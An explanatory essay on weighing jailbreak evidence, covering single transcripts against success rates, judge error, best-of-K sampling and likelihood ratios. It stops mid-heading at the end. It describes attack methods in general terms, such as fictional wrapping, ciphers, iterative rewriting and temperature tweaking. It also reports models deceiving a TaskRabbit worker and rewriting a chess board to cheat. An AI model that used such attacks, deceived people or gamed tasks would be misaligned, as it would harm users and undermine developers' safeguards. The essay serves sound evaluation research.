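# Convergent Evidence and Single Demonstrations in Judging Model Vulnerabilities

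## Attacks, variants and success rates

A vulnerability in an AI model is a weakness that lets someone obtain output the developer meant the model to refuse. People who deliberately search for such weaknesses, called red teamers, can report them in two ways. A single demonstration is one exchange in which the model plainly did what it should not have done. Convergent evidence is many attempts that differ in wording or technique and point to the same weakness. Developers, governments and researchers use both when they decide whether to fix, release or withdraw a model. They disagree about how much each is worth, partly because they judge the evidence differently and partly because they are arguing for different claims without noticing.

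### Why models refuse, and what an attack does

A large language model first learns to produce text from a large body of writing. Its developer then trains it to behave in chosen ways, which include declining certain requests. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) separates hard rules, which neither users nor developers can override, from defaults, which they can. A hard rule covers requests for help with a bomb, whereas a user can override the default against abuse by asking the model to roast him.

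Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a document it calls a constitution, then adds safeguards around the finished model. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two products are the same model, with looser safeguards for vetted users of Mythos. Some safeguards are classifiers, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as smaller AI systems that watch an exchange and block it when the request or the answer looks dangerous. A refusal can therefore come from the model or from a classifier, and a test result describes the model, safeguards and settings together. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions that Anthropic's website adds than without them.

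OpenAI gives two reasons why training leaves gaps. No training process covers every situation, and a model can produce the right output in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) found an example of the second problem. They split the refusals used in safety training into a stock refusal phrase and an explanation of the reason. The stock phrases pushed models towards superficial cues, so that a harmless question about where to "shoot a good photo" could draw a refusal. Training on the explanations alone reduced such mistakes and kept safety about level. The study concerned harmless questions, but a model that relies on superficial cues is presumably also vulnerable to harmful requests that look unfamiliar.

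An attack, or jailbreak, exploits such gaps. The attacker starts with a harmful request, called the base request, that the model would otherwise refuse, and alters the input or the model's settings so that the model answers it. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes the usual method as wrapping the forbidden request in additional content. This may be a fictional scene, a translation into a language rare in the training data, a cipher or an appeal to authority.

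Most attacks come in many versions. A variant is one concrete version with its wording and settings fixed, and an attack family is a group of variants built on the same technique or template. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, studied a technique in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's answers. They ran each of the technique's three templates for one, two and three rounds, which gives nine variants of one family.

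### From base request to success rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the course of a test formally. A tester begins with a set of $n$ base requests, $P_1, \dots, P_n$. The attack $\tau$ turns each base request $P_i$ into an altered input $\tau(P_i)$. The target system $L$, which is the model together with its settings, returns a response. A judge $J$ then compares the response with the original base request and records 1 if it counts as a success for the attacker and 0 if it does not. One input sent and scored in this way is a probe. If each base request gets a single response, the attack success rate (ASR) is

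$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i));\, P_i\big).$$

This is the one-shot rate, which is a share of base requests. Other reports give the share of all probes that succeeded, and some count a base request as broken if any of K responses succeeds (the best-of-K rate). These rules can produce quite different percentages from the same responses, so an ASR means little without the rule used to calculate it.

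The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases to search for, or another language model, and the choice strongly affects the results. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used three judges to score eight attacks on three small open models. The attack that ranked first under two judges ranked last under the third.

Large tests automate the whole process. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a red team's test of four attack families on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. An attacking model generated hundreds of thousands of attempts, and every apparent success received a second, independent judgement.

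### The same input can fail once and succeed the next time

A language model writes its response one piece at a time, normally drawing each piece at random from a set of likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely candidates. The same model can therefore refuse a variant the first time it is sent and answer it the second time.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured how often repeated runs of the same harmful request give different results when no attack is applied. Larsen sent 876 requests to four small open models, two from 2024 and two from 2025. Each model answered each request twenty times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled every response as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of requests received more than one label across the twenty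 runs. Even at temperature zero, which removes random sampling, 5 to 12 percent did. Larsen attributes this remaining variation to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistency in the judge.

Unstable results were concentrated in borderline requests. Nearly nine in ten copyright requests gave unstable results, while none of the self-harm requests did. These figures do not apply directly to the largest models under attack, but those models also sample their words at random. In *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026), the observed success rate rose as the testers sampled more responses per input.

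An attack succeeds with some probability, and one run reveals little about how large that probability is. *The Great Pretender* (2026) illustrates this with an input that succeeds in one of ten tries and another that succeeds in all ten. A test that samples one response per input can score them the same.

### Two testers and what they might be claiming

Suppose two testers examine the same model. Tester A publishes one alarming transcript, in which the model gives detailed and dangerous help after an attack. Tester B rewords each of 20 attacks ten times, sends each of the 200 resulting inputs to the model once, and publishes a count of 60 successes. In the terms above, B ran 200 probes, one for each of 200 variants in 20 attack families, and the ASR was 30 percent of probes. The count does not show how many base requests B used, or whether the successes were spread evenly across the families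 or concentrated in a few. They may well be concentrated if rewordings of the same attack succeed or fail together.

Which tester has the better evidence depends on the claim. The most modest claim is that the model can produce the forbidden output on some input, in some run. A's transcript is direct evidence for this, provided it is genuine and the content really is dangerous. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming a type of "existence proof" and consider it valuable even without a count of successes.

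A failure is reproducible if the same variant works again when somebody resends it. A has not shown this, and neither has B, who sent each variant only once. Companies sometimes make reproducibility a condition of taking a report seriously. For its public safety bug bounty, OpenAI (2026) requires that an attack which hijacks a user's AI agent through planted text work at least half the time. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, objects that this threshold is far too high, because a flaw that appears in only one scenario can still do substantial damage. The objection is sound as far as harm goes, and a rare failure can be worth fixing, but the harm it can do doesn't change how often it occurs.

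A claim that a failure is frequent is a claim about a rate, so it must specify the population the rate applies to. B's 30 percent failure rate describes the 200 inputs that B chose. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish this kind of descriptive statement from an inferential one, which extends the figure to untested requests. The inference holds only if the tester can say what wider set of requests and attacks the sample represents. Because B's inputs were all attacks, the rate doesn't show how often the model will fail for ordinary users, and it indicates how often real attackers will succeed only to the extent that their attacks resemble B's.

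Breadth is different from frequency. A failure can be broad across wordings, so that rephrasing the attack does not stop it, or across base requests, so that one technique unlocks many kinds of harmful help. A universal jailbreak works across a broad set of requests in a domain, though the threshold varies from study to study. B's rewordings are relevant to breadth across wordings, but only a breakdown by family would show how many of the ten versions of each attack succeeded. A family of variants can also work on a broader set of requests than any single member does. Maple and colleagues tested a family of nine variants on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model from 2025. The best variant succeeded on 75 percent of base requests, while at least one of the nine succeeded on 93 percent, a figure they call union coverage.

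The fifth claim is that the failure has a particular cause, for instance that the model refuses based on keywords and the attacks avoid them. A developer needs to know the cause to make a lasting repair, but successful attacks alone seldom establish it. B's 60 successes may exploit one weakness or several. Kim and Kim reached their causal finding through a different kind of experiment from either tester's, changing one component of the training data and comparing the resulting models.

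The existence of a failure is nearly useless for judging whether one model is safer than another, because almost every model has one. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced models, records vulnerabilities in every system the institute examined, but also a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to break two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested four leading models under identical conditions for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to break each one reliably. The highest estimate was more than a hundred times the lowest, though any of the four models might still have produced an alarming transcript.

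### How far a result should move belief

The likelihood ratio is the standard measure of how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to safety tests. Let $H_1$ be the hypothesis that a model carries an elevated risk and $H_0$ the hypothesis that its risk is acceptable. For a result $r$ the ratio is

$$\Lambda(r) = \frac{P(r \mid H_1)}{P(r \mid H_0)},$$

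that is, how much more probable the result is if the first hypothesis is true than if the second is. Multiplying the odds one held beforehand by $\Lambda$ gives the odds one should hold afterwards.

Suppose a developer puts the odds that a model is risky at 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. A red team then spends a week on the model and finds a successful attack. If a week of red teaming succeeds against 90 percent of risky models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The odds become 9 to 4, and the probability rises to about 69 percent. If the team is skilled enough to succeed against 85 percent of acceptable models as well, the ratio drops to 0.9/0.85, or about 1.06, and the probability rises only from 20 percent to 21. Kaur uses these rates as illustrations, not measurements of any real team, and concludes that a procedure that succeeds equally often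 against safe and unsafe models provides no evidence about whether a given model is safe.

The likelihood ratio depends on which two hypotheses it compares. Tester A's transcript can have a very large ratio for "this failure can happen" against "it cannot", because a genuine transcript could hardly exist if the failure were impossible. The same transcript can have a ratio close to 1 for "this model is worse than its rivals" against "it is no worse".

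### Enough, or next to nothing

Two reasonable intuitions conflict here. One is that a single counterexample is enough. In program verification, a safety property states that some bad thing never happens, so one recorded run in which it happens refutes the statement for good. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) applies this to AI security (the symbols in the title stand for "for every case" and "there is a case"). No number of passed tests offsets the one failure, because the property covers every input. Severity also supports this view. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks allows one sufficiently dangerous output to raise the grade, even if the technique behind it is narrow or unreliable.

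According to the other intuition, one anecdote proves little. A persistent tester can extract something bad from almost any model, so withdrawing every model with one known failure would leave few if any. The tester also chooses which transcript to publish, and the reader seldom learns how many attempts failed. Nguyen and colleagues write that a single successful example demonstrates a vulnerability but does not establish how consistently the attack succeeds or how much effort it takes.

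The two views came into conflict in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9. Three days later the US government, aware of a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards, barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic could not check nationalities, so it shut off access for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company argued that "a narrow potential jailbreak" should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that the same standard would halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic later tested other models and, when the government lifted the controls on June 30, reported that weaker ones could identify the same software flaws. It had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The administration pointed to its source, which it called a "highly credible trusted partner".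 While access was still suspended, CNAS judged the severity of the failure unresolved and recommended a standing government process to reproduce any reported attack, try variants of it and run it against other models.

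## What one successful attack can establish

Tester A's transcript looks like a counterexample to a claim about every case, so it seems to need no statistics.

1. The safety claim is that the model will not do X.
2. On this occasion the model did X.
3. The judgement that its output was X is correct.
4. The result reproduces.
5. Therefore the safety claim is false.

If the premises hold, the conclusion follows. But each premise can fail, and the conclusion is narrower than it first appears.

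### How strong a claim the transcript refutes

The transcript refutes the safety claim only if the developer meant the claim to cover the inputs and settings used in the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues treat this scope as part of a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, resources and access. Some attacks change the developer's standing instructions to the model or the settings that control how it picks words. If such an attack succeeds, it refutes a claim that the model is safe under all settings, but not a claim about the company's website if visitors there can't change either.

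A claim that no input can make a model produce a given output is almost certainly false, even before testing. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) describe the work of Microsoft's AI red team in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*. They cite theoretical and experimental results that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. They argue that safety training makes attacks harder but not impossible. Refuting a claim that an attack can never succeed is therefore easy and provides little information. Refuting a limited claim would be much more informative, for instance the claim that no visitor to the website can get usable weapons instructions in an afternoon.

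### What the model did, and who decides

The evidence needed also depends on the exact claim. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) objects that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, without establishing whether a user could act on it, and that they rarely compare the content with what a motivated person could find through an ordinary web search. A transcript can show that a model wrote instructions for making a dangerous substance, but showing that it gave a novice help unavailable elsewhere also requires a comparison with people who lack the model. Part of the dispute over Fable 5 was about this added help. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could spot the same software flaws bore on how much help the jailbreak added, not on whether it existed.

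Somebody then has to decide whether the output qualifies. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge $J$ from the true success criterion $s$, which one can think of as an expert's ruling on whether the response breaks a stated policy. The tester observes $J = 1$, but the argument holds only if $s = 1$. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, language models judge simple matters such as hate speech well but are less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where only specialists can assess the content accurately. An automated judge could pass a confidently written recipe that wouldn't work because of a mistake in the chemistry. A single demonstration is easier to check for such mistakes than a large test, because a specialist can spend a day on one response but not on each of 200.

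### Whether it has to happen again

Karl Popper, who put refutation at the centre of scientific method, counted a theory as refuted only when somebody found a reproducible effect that contradicts it. In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) held that "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science". He also conceded that no disproof is conclusive, because a defender can always call the result unreliable, adjust a definition or question the experimenter's honesty. He therefore proposed that when others can repeat an experiment, scientists should either accept its result or reject it on the strength of a counter-experiment. By that rule, a developer who doubts a jailbreak report should resend the input rather than redefine "dangerous" after reading the transcript.

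Popper's requirement suits laws of nature better than it suits language models, because a model that samples its words at random can fail only some of the time, and a real failure may not recur when somebody looks for it. If a variant succeeds with probability 0.1, there is about a 35 percent chance that ten resends will all fail. It takes 29 resends to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one repeat.

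A trustworthy log of the original exchange would refute "never" by itself, so the argument does not strictly need the reproduction premise. Reproduction matters because outsiders seldom have such a log, and a successful repeat makes it much less likely that the result came from forgery, a copying error or confusion over which model answered. It does less to rule out a judging error, because the judge may make the same mistake again.

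A fair attempt at reproduction also keeps the settings fixed. *The Great Pretender* gives the example of a jailbreak whose success rate rises from 10 percent at temperature zero to 40 percent at temperature one, only because the model samples more widely, and criticizes most papers for neither fixing nor reporting the temperature. The number of resends matters too. In Larsen's study of plain harmful requests to small open models, classifying a request from a single response was wrong 7.6 percent of the time. Larsen recommends at least ten responses, which brought reliability to 98 percent.

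### What remains unknown once "cannot" is false

If every premise holds, the tester has established that the model can do X under the stated conditions. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their team still does not know at this point how likely the same prompt, or a similar one, is to draw a harmful response again, why it worked, or which other approaches would work too. In the terms used earlier, these are the rate, the cause and the breadth of the failure. They write that conventional software flaws, by contrast, are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to grade for severity.

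For some failures, a single output is hardly evidence. In an operation before 2025, the Microsoft team tested an image generator for gender bias, using descriptions of people, such as a secretary and a boss, that didn't specify gender. They sent each description 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. One picture of a male boss would have been very little evidence of bias, since an unbiased generator would draw one about half the time.

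Medicine has a closer parallel to the jailbreak transcript. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, argue that some reports of drug reactions in a single patient need no further confirmation. One of their examples is a kidney stone made almost entirely of the drug. A stone containing only a little of the drug does not qualify, because the drug may have settled on an existing stone. They say separate studies are still needed to quantify the risk, even in these definitive cases. The stone proves that the drug harmed this patient, but it does not show how many other patients the drug will harm.

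The composition of the stone shows how the drug did its damage, but a transcript contains only an input and an output, so it doesn't show why an attack worked. An attack usually changes several things about a request at once, and finding out which of them mattered takes a comparison. In another operation, Microsoft's testers found that a model that accepted both text and images usually refused illegal requests in the text but often complied when the request was inside an image. This comparison showed that the weakness was in the image input, which one successful image could not have shown.

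### Kaur's ratio for "capable" against "incapable"

Kaur expresses the strength of the existence argument as a likelihood ratio. One hypothesis is that the model is capable of producing the output under some method of eliciting it, and the rival is that it is incapable under any. Let $\varepsilon$ be the false-positive probability, the chance that the testing procedure reports a reproduced failure although the model is incapable. Then

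$$\Lambda' = \frac{P(\text{reproduced failure} \mid \text{capable})}{P(\text{reproduced failure} \mid \text{incapable})} \approx \frac{1}{\varepsilon}.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, the ratio is 100. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 4 that the model was capable should now hold odds of 25 to 1, a rise in probability from 20 to 96 percent. A tester makes $\varepsilon$ small by checking the premises about judging and reproduction.

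The formula assumes that the procedure almost always finds the failure in models capable of it, so the numerator is close to 1. Real procedures miss some failures. If this one finds the failure in only a fifth of capable models, the ratio is 0.2/0.01, or 20, which is still strong evidence but much weaker than a ratio of 100.

Passing a test can't establish that a model is invulnerable the way one successful attack can establish that it is vulnerable. A model that fails on one prompt in 100,000 will pass a 520-prompt test 99.5 percent of the time, and a model that can't fail will pass every time. Because these probabilities are nearly equal, a pass barely helps to tell the two models apart.

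### One failure in 520 prompts

The analysis is different when the question is how often a model fails. Kaur takes 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test set called AdvBench, and asks whether a run with no failures or a run with exactly one carries more evidence. The hypotheses are that the model fails at rate $p$ and that it fails at half that rate. Kaur chose half because, by her account, safety reports claim a 50 percent reduction more often than any other improvement. The calculation treats the prompts as independent, but prompts built from shared templates are not.

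With $n$ prompts, the chance of a clean run is $(1-p)^n$ at the higher rate and $(1-p/2)^n$ at the lower, so the likelihood ratio for the higher rate is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n}.$$

For exactly one failure, any of the $n$ prompts could be the one that fails. That gives

$$\Lambda_1 = \frac{n\,p\,(1-p)^{n-1}}{n\,(p/2)\,(1-p/2)^{n-1}} = 2\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^{n-1}.$$

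The factor of 2 comes from the failure, which is twice as probable at the higher rate. The other factor comes from the $n-1$ prompts the model passed, each of which slightly favours the lower rate.

When $p$ is small, the fraction in brackets is close to $e^{-p/2}$. The natural logarithms of the two ratios are then about $-np/2$ for the clean run and $\ln 2 - np/2$ for the single failure. The results are equally strong, in opposite directions, when

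$$\frac{np}{2} = \ln 2 - \frac{np}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p^{\times} = \frac{\ln 2}{n} = \frac{0.693}{520} \approx 0.00133.$$

Kaur calls this the crossing rate. The table gives her values in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. A clean run always favours the lower rate.

| Higher rate $p$ (tested against $p/2$) | Clean run, bits | Exactly one failure, bits | The one failure favours |
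|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.779 | 2.772 | the lower rate |
| 0.005 | 1.882 | 0.879 | the lower rate |
| 0.001 | 0.375 | 0.625 | the higher rate |
| 0.0001 | 0.038 | 0.963 | the higher rate |
| 0.00001 | 0.004 | 0.996 | the higher rate |

For rare harms, the single failure is stronger evidence than the clean run, but it still provides at most one bit, which would double the odds that the model has the higher of the two rates. For common harms, the clean run is stronger evidence.

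The first two rows are surprising. At $p = 0.01$, one dangerous answer in 520 is evidence that the model is the safer of the two. The average number of failures would be 5.2 at the higher rate and 2.6 at the lower, so a single failure is below both averages, but much further below the first. The probability of exactly one failure is about 2.8 percent at the higher rate and 19 percent at the lower, so this result is nearly seven times as probable if the model is safer. It would take four failures for the evidence to favour the higher rate. The evidence switches direction when $p$ is about 0.00267, twice the crossing rate, where one failure is no evidence either way.

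None of this revives the claim that the model cannot fail. Both hypotheses allow failures, and the comparison is only between two rates.

It also depends on knowing that there were 520 prompts. At $p = 0.01$, a failure doubles the odds of the higher rate, and about 138 passes halve them. A tester who sees one failure in a single prompt has one bit of evidence for the higher rate, one who sees it in roughly 139 prompts has almost none, and one who sees it in 520 has nearly three bits for the lower rate. All three could publish the same transcript. A published anecdote usually comes without a denominator, and its author may have selected it from many attempts, so a reader cannot tell which row of the table applies, or whether any does.

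Kaur's broader concept is the evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which one result can move the odds within a given testing budget. She defines one ceiling for raising the odds and another for lowering them. On a benchmark, a failure on every prompt raises the odds most, and a clean run lowers them most. How much a clean run lowers them depends on how rare the harm is. At $p = 0.01$, 138 clean prompts halve the odds of the higher rate and 458 cut them tenfold. At $p = 0.0001$, the same reductions take 13,862 and 46,049 prompts. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, even a clean run cannot halve the odds for rates below about 0.000014. A clean run still sets an upper limit on the rate (no failures in 520 prompts puts it below 0.57 percent with 95 percent confidence), but for a catastrophic harm that limit may be far too high to reassure anyone.

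Kaur warns against comparing the capability ratio of $1/\varepsilon$ with the ratio for a clean run, because the two ratios concern different questions and the comparison makes a failure look eighteen times as informative as a clean run. When she scores both results against the same pair of rates, at $p = 0.001$, the failure provides only 1.7 times as many bits.

### The dispute over anecdotes

Some researchers think the field relies too heavily on single episodes. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares research on scheming with the attempts of the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Scheming means a model covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend. In the ape research, a chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers collected such examples without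 working out how often they would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted everything his chimpanzee signed, he found the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

The best-known AI example comes from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which described the model posing as a blind person to get a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. Retellings often omitted that a researcher had suggested the site and done the browsing. The transcript is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what other hints the model received. This leaves it unclear whether the model did all of X in the argument above or only part of it.

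Summerfield and colleagues think researchers can still publish examples, but should report with each one how often the behaviour occurred and in what circumstances. In results they cite, two 2025 models tried to cheat against a strong chess program by rewriting the board, OpenAI's o3 in 74 percent of games and DeepSeek R1 in 8 percent. A single transcript of an attempt might have looked equally damning for either model, despite the difference in rates.

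Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the defence that one case is enough when the worst case is the concern. They reply that if a tennis player calls an opponent's good serve out, a single call does not reveal whether the player cheated or made a mistake, and only a pattern would tell us whether to expect it again. This is convincing for scheming, which is partly a claim about propensity (the tendency to attempt something), but less so for jailbreaks. A transcript obtained by attack is mainly evidence of capability, and if a model gives an attacker a working weapon design, the damage is the same whether or not the output was typical. They also object that perfect behaviour is a poor baseline, because random variation will produce lapses without any bad intent. But if a developer has claimed that the model always refuses, perfect behaviour is what the test is meant to check.

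The other reply to the critics is that red teaming exists partly to find failures nobody has thought to count. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), red teaming has an advantage over benchmarks here because red teams can design inputs for the particular system and look for unexpected failures. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a benchmark can only measure kinds of harm that somebody has already defined. In one operation before 2025, they connected a jailbroken model to speech software to build a system that could carry out a scam from start to finish in a spoken conversation with the victim. That showed the scam was feasible, and a success rate would have added little at that stage. Likelihood ratios don't capture the value of finding a new kind of failure, because calculating them requires hypotheses that somebody has already named.

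A single failure can be worth publishing as a discovery, but it does not show that the failure is frequent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a red team's findings depend on its members, instructions, tools and number of rounds. Summerfield and colleagues observe that even when researchers attach careful caveats, later papers cite the results as firmer evidence than they are. Microsoft's red team uses its discoveries to define new categories of harm and help build probes for them, while partner teams run the safety benchmarks.

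## How repeated attempts and judging errors shape a reported success

A reported success is the result of a number of attempts and a judge's decision about which to count. Reports often omit both the number of attempts and the judge's error rate, whether they describe one success, like tester A's, or 60, like tester B's. Extra attempts distort claims about how often a failure happens but don't by themselves weaken the claim that it can happen. Judging errors can undermine both claims, and each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to make an error.

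### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose each response to a given input succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, start from the chance that every attempt fails. As with a clean run of prompts, this is $(1-p)^K$ for $K$ attempts. In every other case at least one succeeds, so

$$P(\text{at least one success in } K \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^K.$$

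If each attempt independently succeeds with probability $p = 0.01$, the chance of at least one success is 1 percent with one attempt, about 60 percent with 90 attempts and about 98 percent with 392, because $0.99^{392}$ is roughly 0.02. The model's vulnerability stays the same throughout these attempts.

B sent each of 200 inputs once and counted 60 successes. If B had instead tried each input up to ten times, stopping at the first success, and published only the final count, a 3.5 percent chance of success per response would have produced the same 60 on average.

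### A published 0.89 against 0.31

The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues proposed an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how a model picks its words. They compared it with GCG, an established attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request. On Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023, they reported an ASR of 0.89 for their attack and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

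Chouldechova and colleagues found that the two figures came from different numbers of attempts. For the new attack, Huang's team sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per base request, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one for the judge, so the 0.89 is close to a best-of-392 rate. For GCG, they sampled a single response, so the 0.31 is a one-shot rate. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a drug trial that sets two-year survival on one treatment against three-year survival on another. The new attack may still be better, but these figures can't establish that. Chouldechova's team suggests giving GCG 392 tries as well, using the strings its search generates along the way.

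They also tested whether the settings themselves made the models more vulnerable by drawing 49 responses per request from two Llama 2 models at each of the 49 settings. The one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, but the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature.

The best-of-49 rate can rise while the one-shot rate stays the same. Suppose that at a low temperature two requests out of ten always succeed and the other eight never do. The one-shot rate is 20 percent, and so is the best-of-49 rate, because resending the other eight never works. Suppose that at a higher temperature each of the ten succeeds a fifth of the time. The one-shot rate is still 20 percent, but the best-of-49 rate is almost 100 percent. Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder version of this. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above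 zero for others, and a small chance per attempt is enough for an attacker who can try many times.

Repeating a plain request can succeed nearly as often as using an elaborate attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 base requests from an earlier comparison of 17 attacks and sent them unaltered to Llama 2 7B. With 50 responses per request at a very high temperature of 2.0, 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once. The best attack in the earlier comparison had scored 88 percent with about 50 tries per request, and most of the others had scored below 60 percent.

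The 83 and 88 percent came from different judges, so the gap between them means little. Chouldechova and colleagues also point out that some of the 160 requests are harmless, such as one asking how adult content creators manage their online presence. Of the ten requests about political activity, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two. Some of the 83 percent may therefore be proper answers to acceptable questions. Even so, the result is a good reason to doubt any best-of-K rate published without the rate for plain requests resent the same number of times.

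### Requests of unequal difficulty

The formula applies to one request at a time, and putting an average success rate into it gives the wrong answer for a whole test set. Suppose half the requests succeed 2 percent of the time and the other half never do. Using the average rate of 1 percent, the formula predicts that 98 percent of requests will succeed within 392 attempts, but only half of them can ever succeed.

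Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in attacks on leading models of 2024, using 159 harmful requests. For any one request, the chance that every attempt would fail dropped exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula implies. But the average success rate over all requests rose much more slowly, because a few requests were very resistant. Llama 3 8B was the exception, because every request succeeded within the number of attempts allowed, so there was no resistant group to slow the average.

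Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this to predict what a patient attacker could do. They assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large $K$ this gives

$$\text{best-of-}K \text{ rate} \approx 1 - C K^{-b},$$

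where $C$ and $b$ depend on the attack, the model, the judge and the set of requests. If $b$ is 0.3, for instance, ten times as many attempts halve the share of requests that remain unbroken.

The first formula gives unreliable predictions when each request's success probability is estimated from a small test. A request with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimate of zero, so the formula predicts that it will never succeed. But a request with a true probability of 0.001 has a 90 percent chance of no successes in 100 attempts and a 63 percent chance of at least one in 1,000. Feng and colleagues predicted best-of-1,000 rates from 100 attempts per request, for three attacks on two models. Putting the estimated probabilities directly into the formula gave an average error of 12 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for their own method.

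The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 model, Feng and colleagues found that randomly altering letters and capitalization did worse than a trained attack generator on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal. They tested eight attacks with 50 base requests on three models, Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B from 2023 and Qwen3 8B from 2025. On Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64 percent of requests, and one that wraps the request in nested fiction succeeded on 32 percent. But the rewriting attack could draw up to 25 responses per request, and the fiction attack only one. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five responses per request, the rewriting attack's success rate fell to 16 percent and the fiction attack's rose to 66 percent. The change also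 cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. The researchers did not repeat the runs to see how much the figures vary by chance.

A best-of-$K$ rate is still legitimate. Feng and colleagues argue that it describes real danger better than a one-shot rate, because attackers can automate thousands of attempts and need only one to work. That argument is convincing for a model that runs on the attacker's own computer, but a company that hosts a model can cut an attacker off. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) avoided testing hosted models partly because harmful queries often got accounts suspended. $K$ should therefore equal the number of tries a real attacker would get.

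### What a judge adds and what it misses

Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, the share of responses that really meet the criterion for success. A judge has a true-positive rate (TPR), the share of real successes that it recognises, and a false-positive rate (FPR), the share of unsuccessful responses that it wrongly passes. Chouldechova and colleagues add the two sources of reported success together:

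$$\text{expected ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

In their example, two models are equally vulnerable, with $\alpha = 0.5$, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the responses from each. Its mistakes can still differ. On the first model's responses it might have a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, and on the second's a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30. The expected ASR is then

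$$0.76 \times 0.5 + 0.16 \times 0.5 = 0.46$$

for the first model and

$$0.90 \times 0.5 + 0.30 \times 0.5 = 0.60$$

for the second. The second model looks clearly less safe, although the only difference is in the judge's mistakes.

If both error rates are known, the formula also works backwards:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

B reported an ASR of 30 percent, or 60 of 200 responses. A judge with the second pair of error rates would pass that many on average even if all 200 were failures, so B's result would not be evidence of any success. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) measured an FPR of 2.3 percent and a TPR of 76.4 percent for their own judge in *AI Security Leaderboard*, the full report behind FAR.AI's ranking. With those rates, B's 60 reported successes would correspond to about 75 real ones.

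Even a judge with a low FPR can report mostly false successes when real ones are rare. Suppose a judge with the FAR.AI error rates scores 10,000 responses from a well-defended model, of which 100 are real successes. It counts about 76 of those as successes, along with about 228 of the other 9,900. Three quarters of the reported successes are then false, so a tester who publishes one at random will probably publish a false one.

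### 144 of 150, or four

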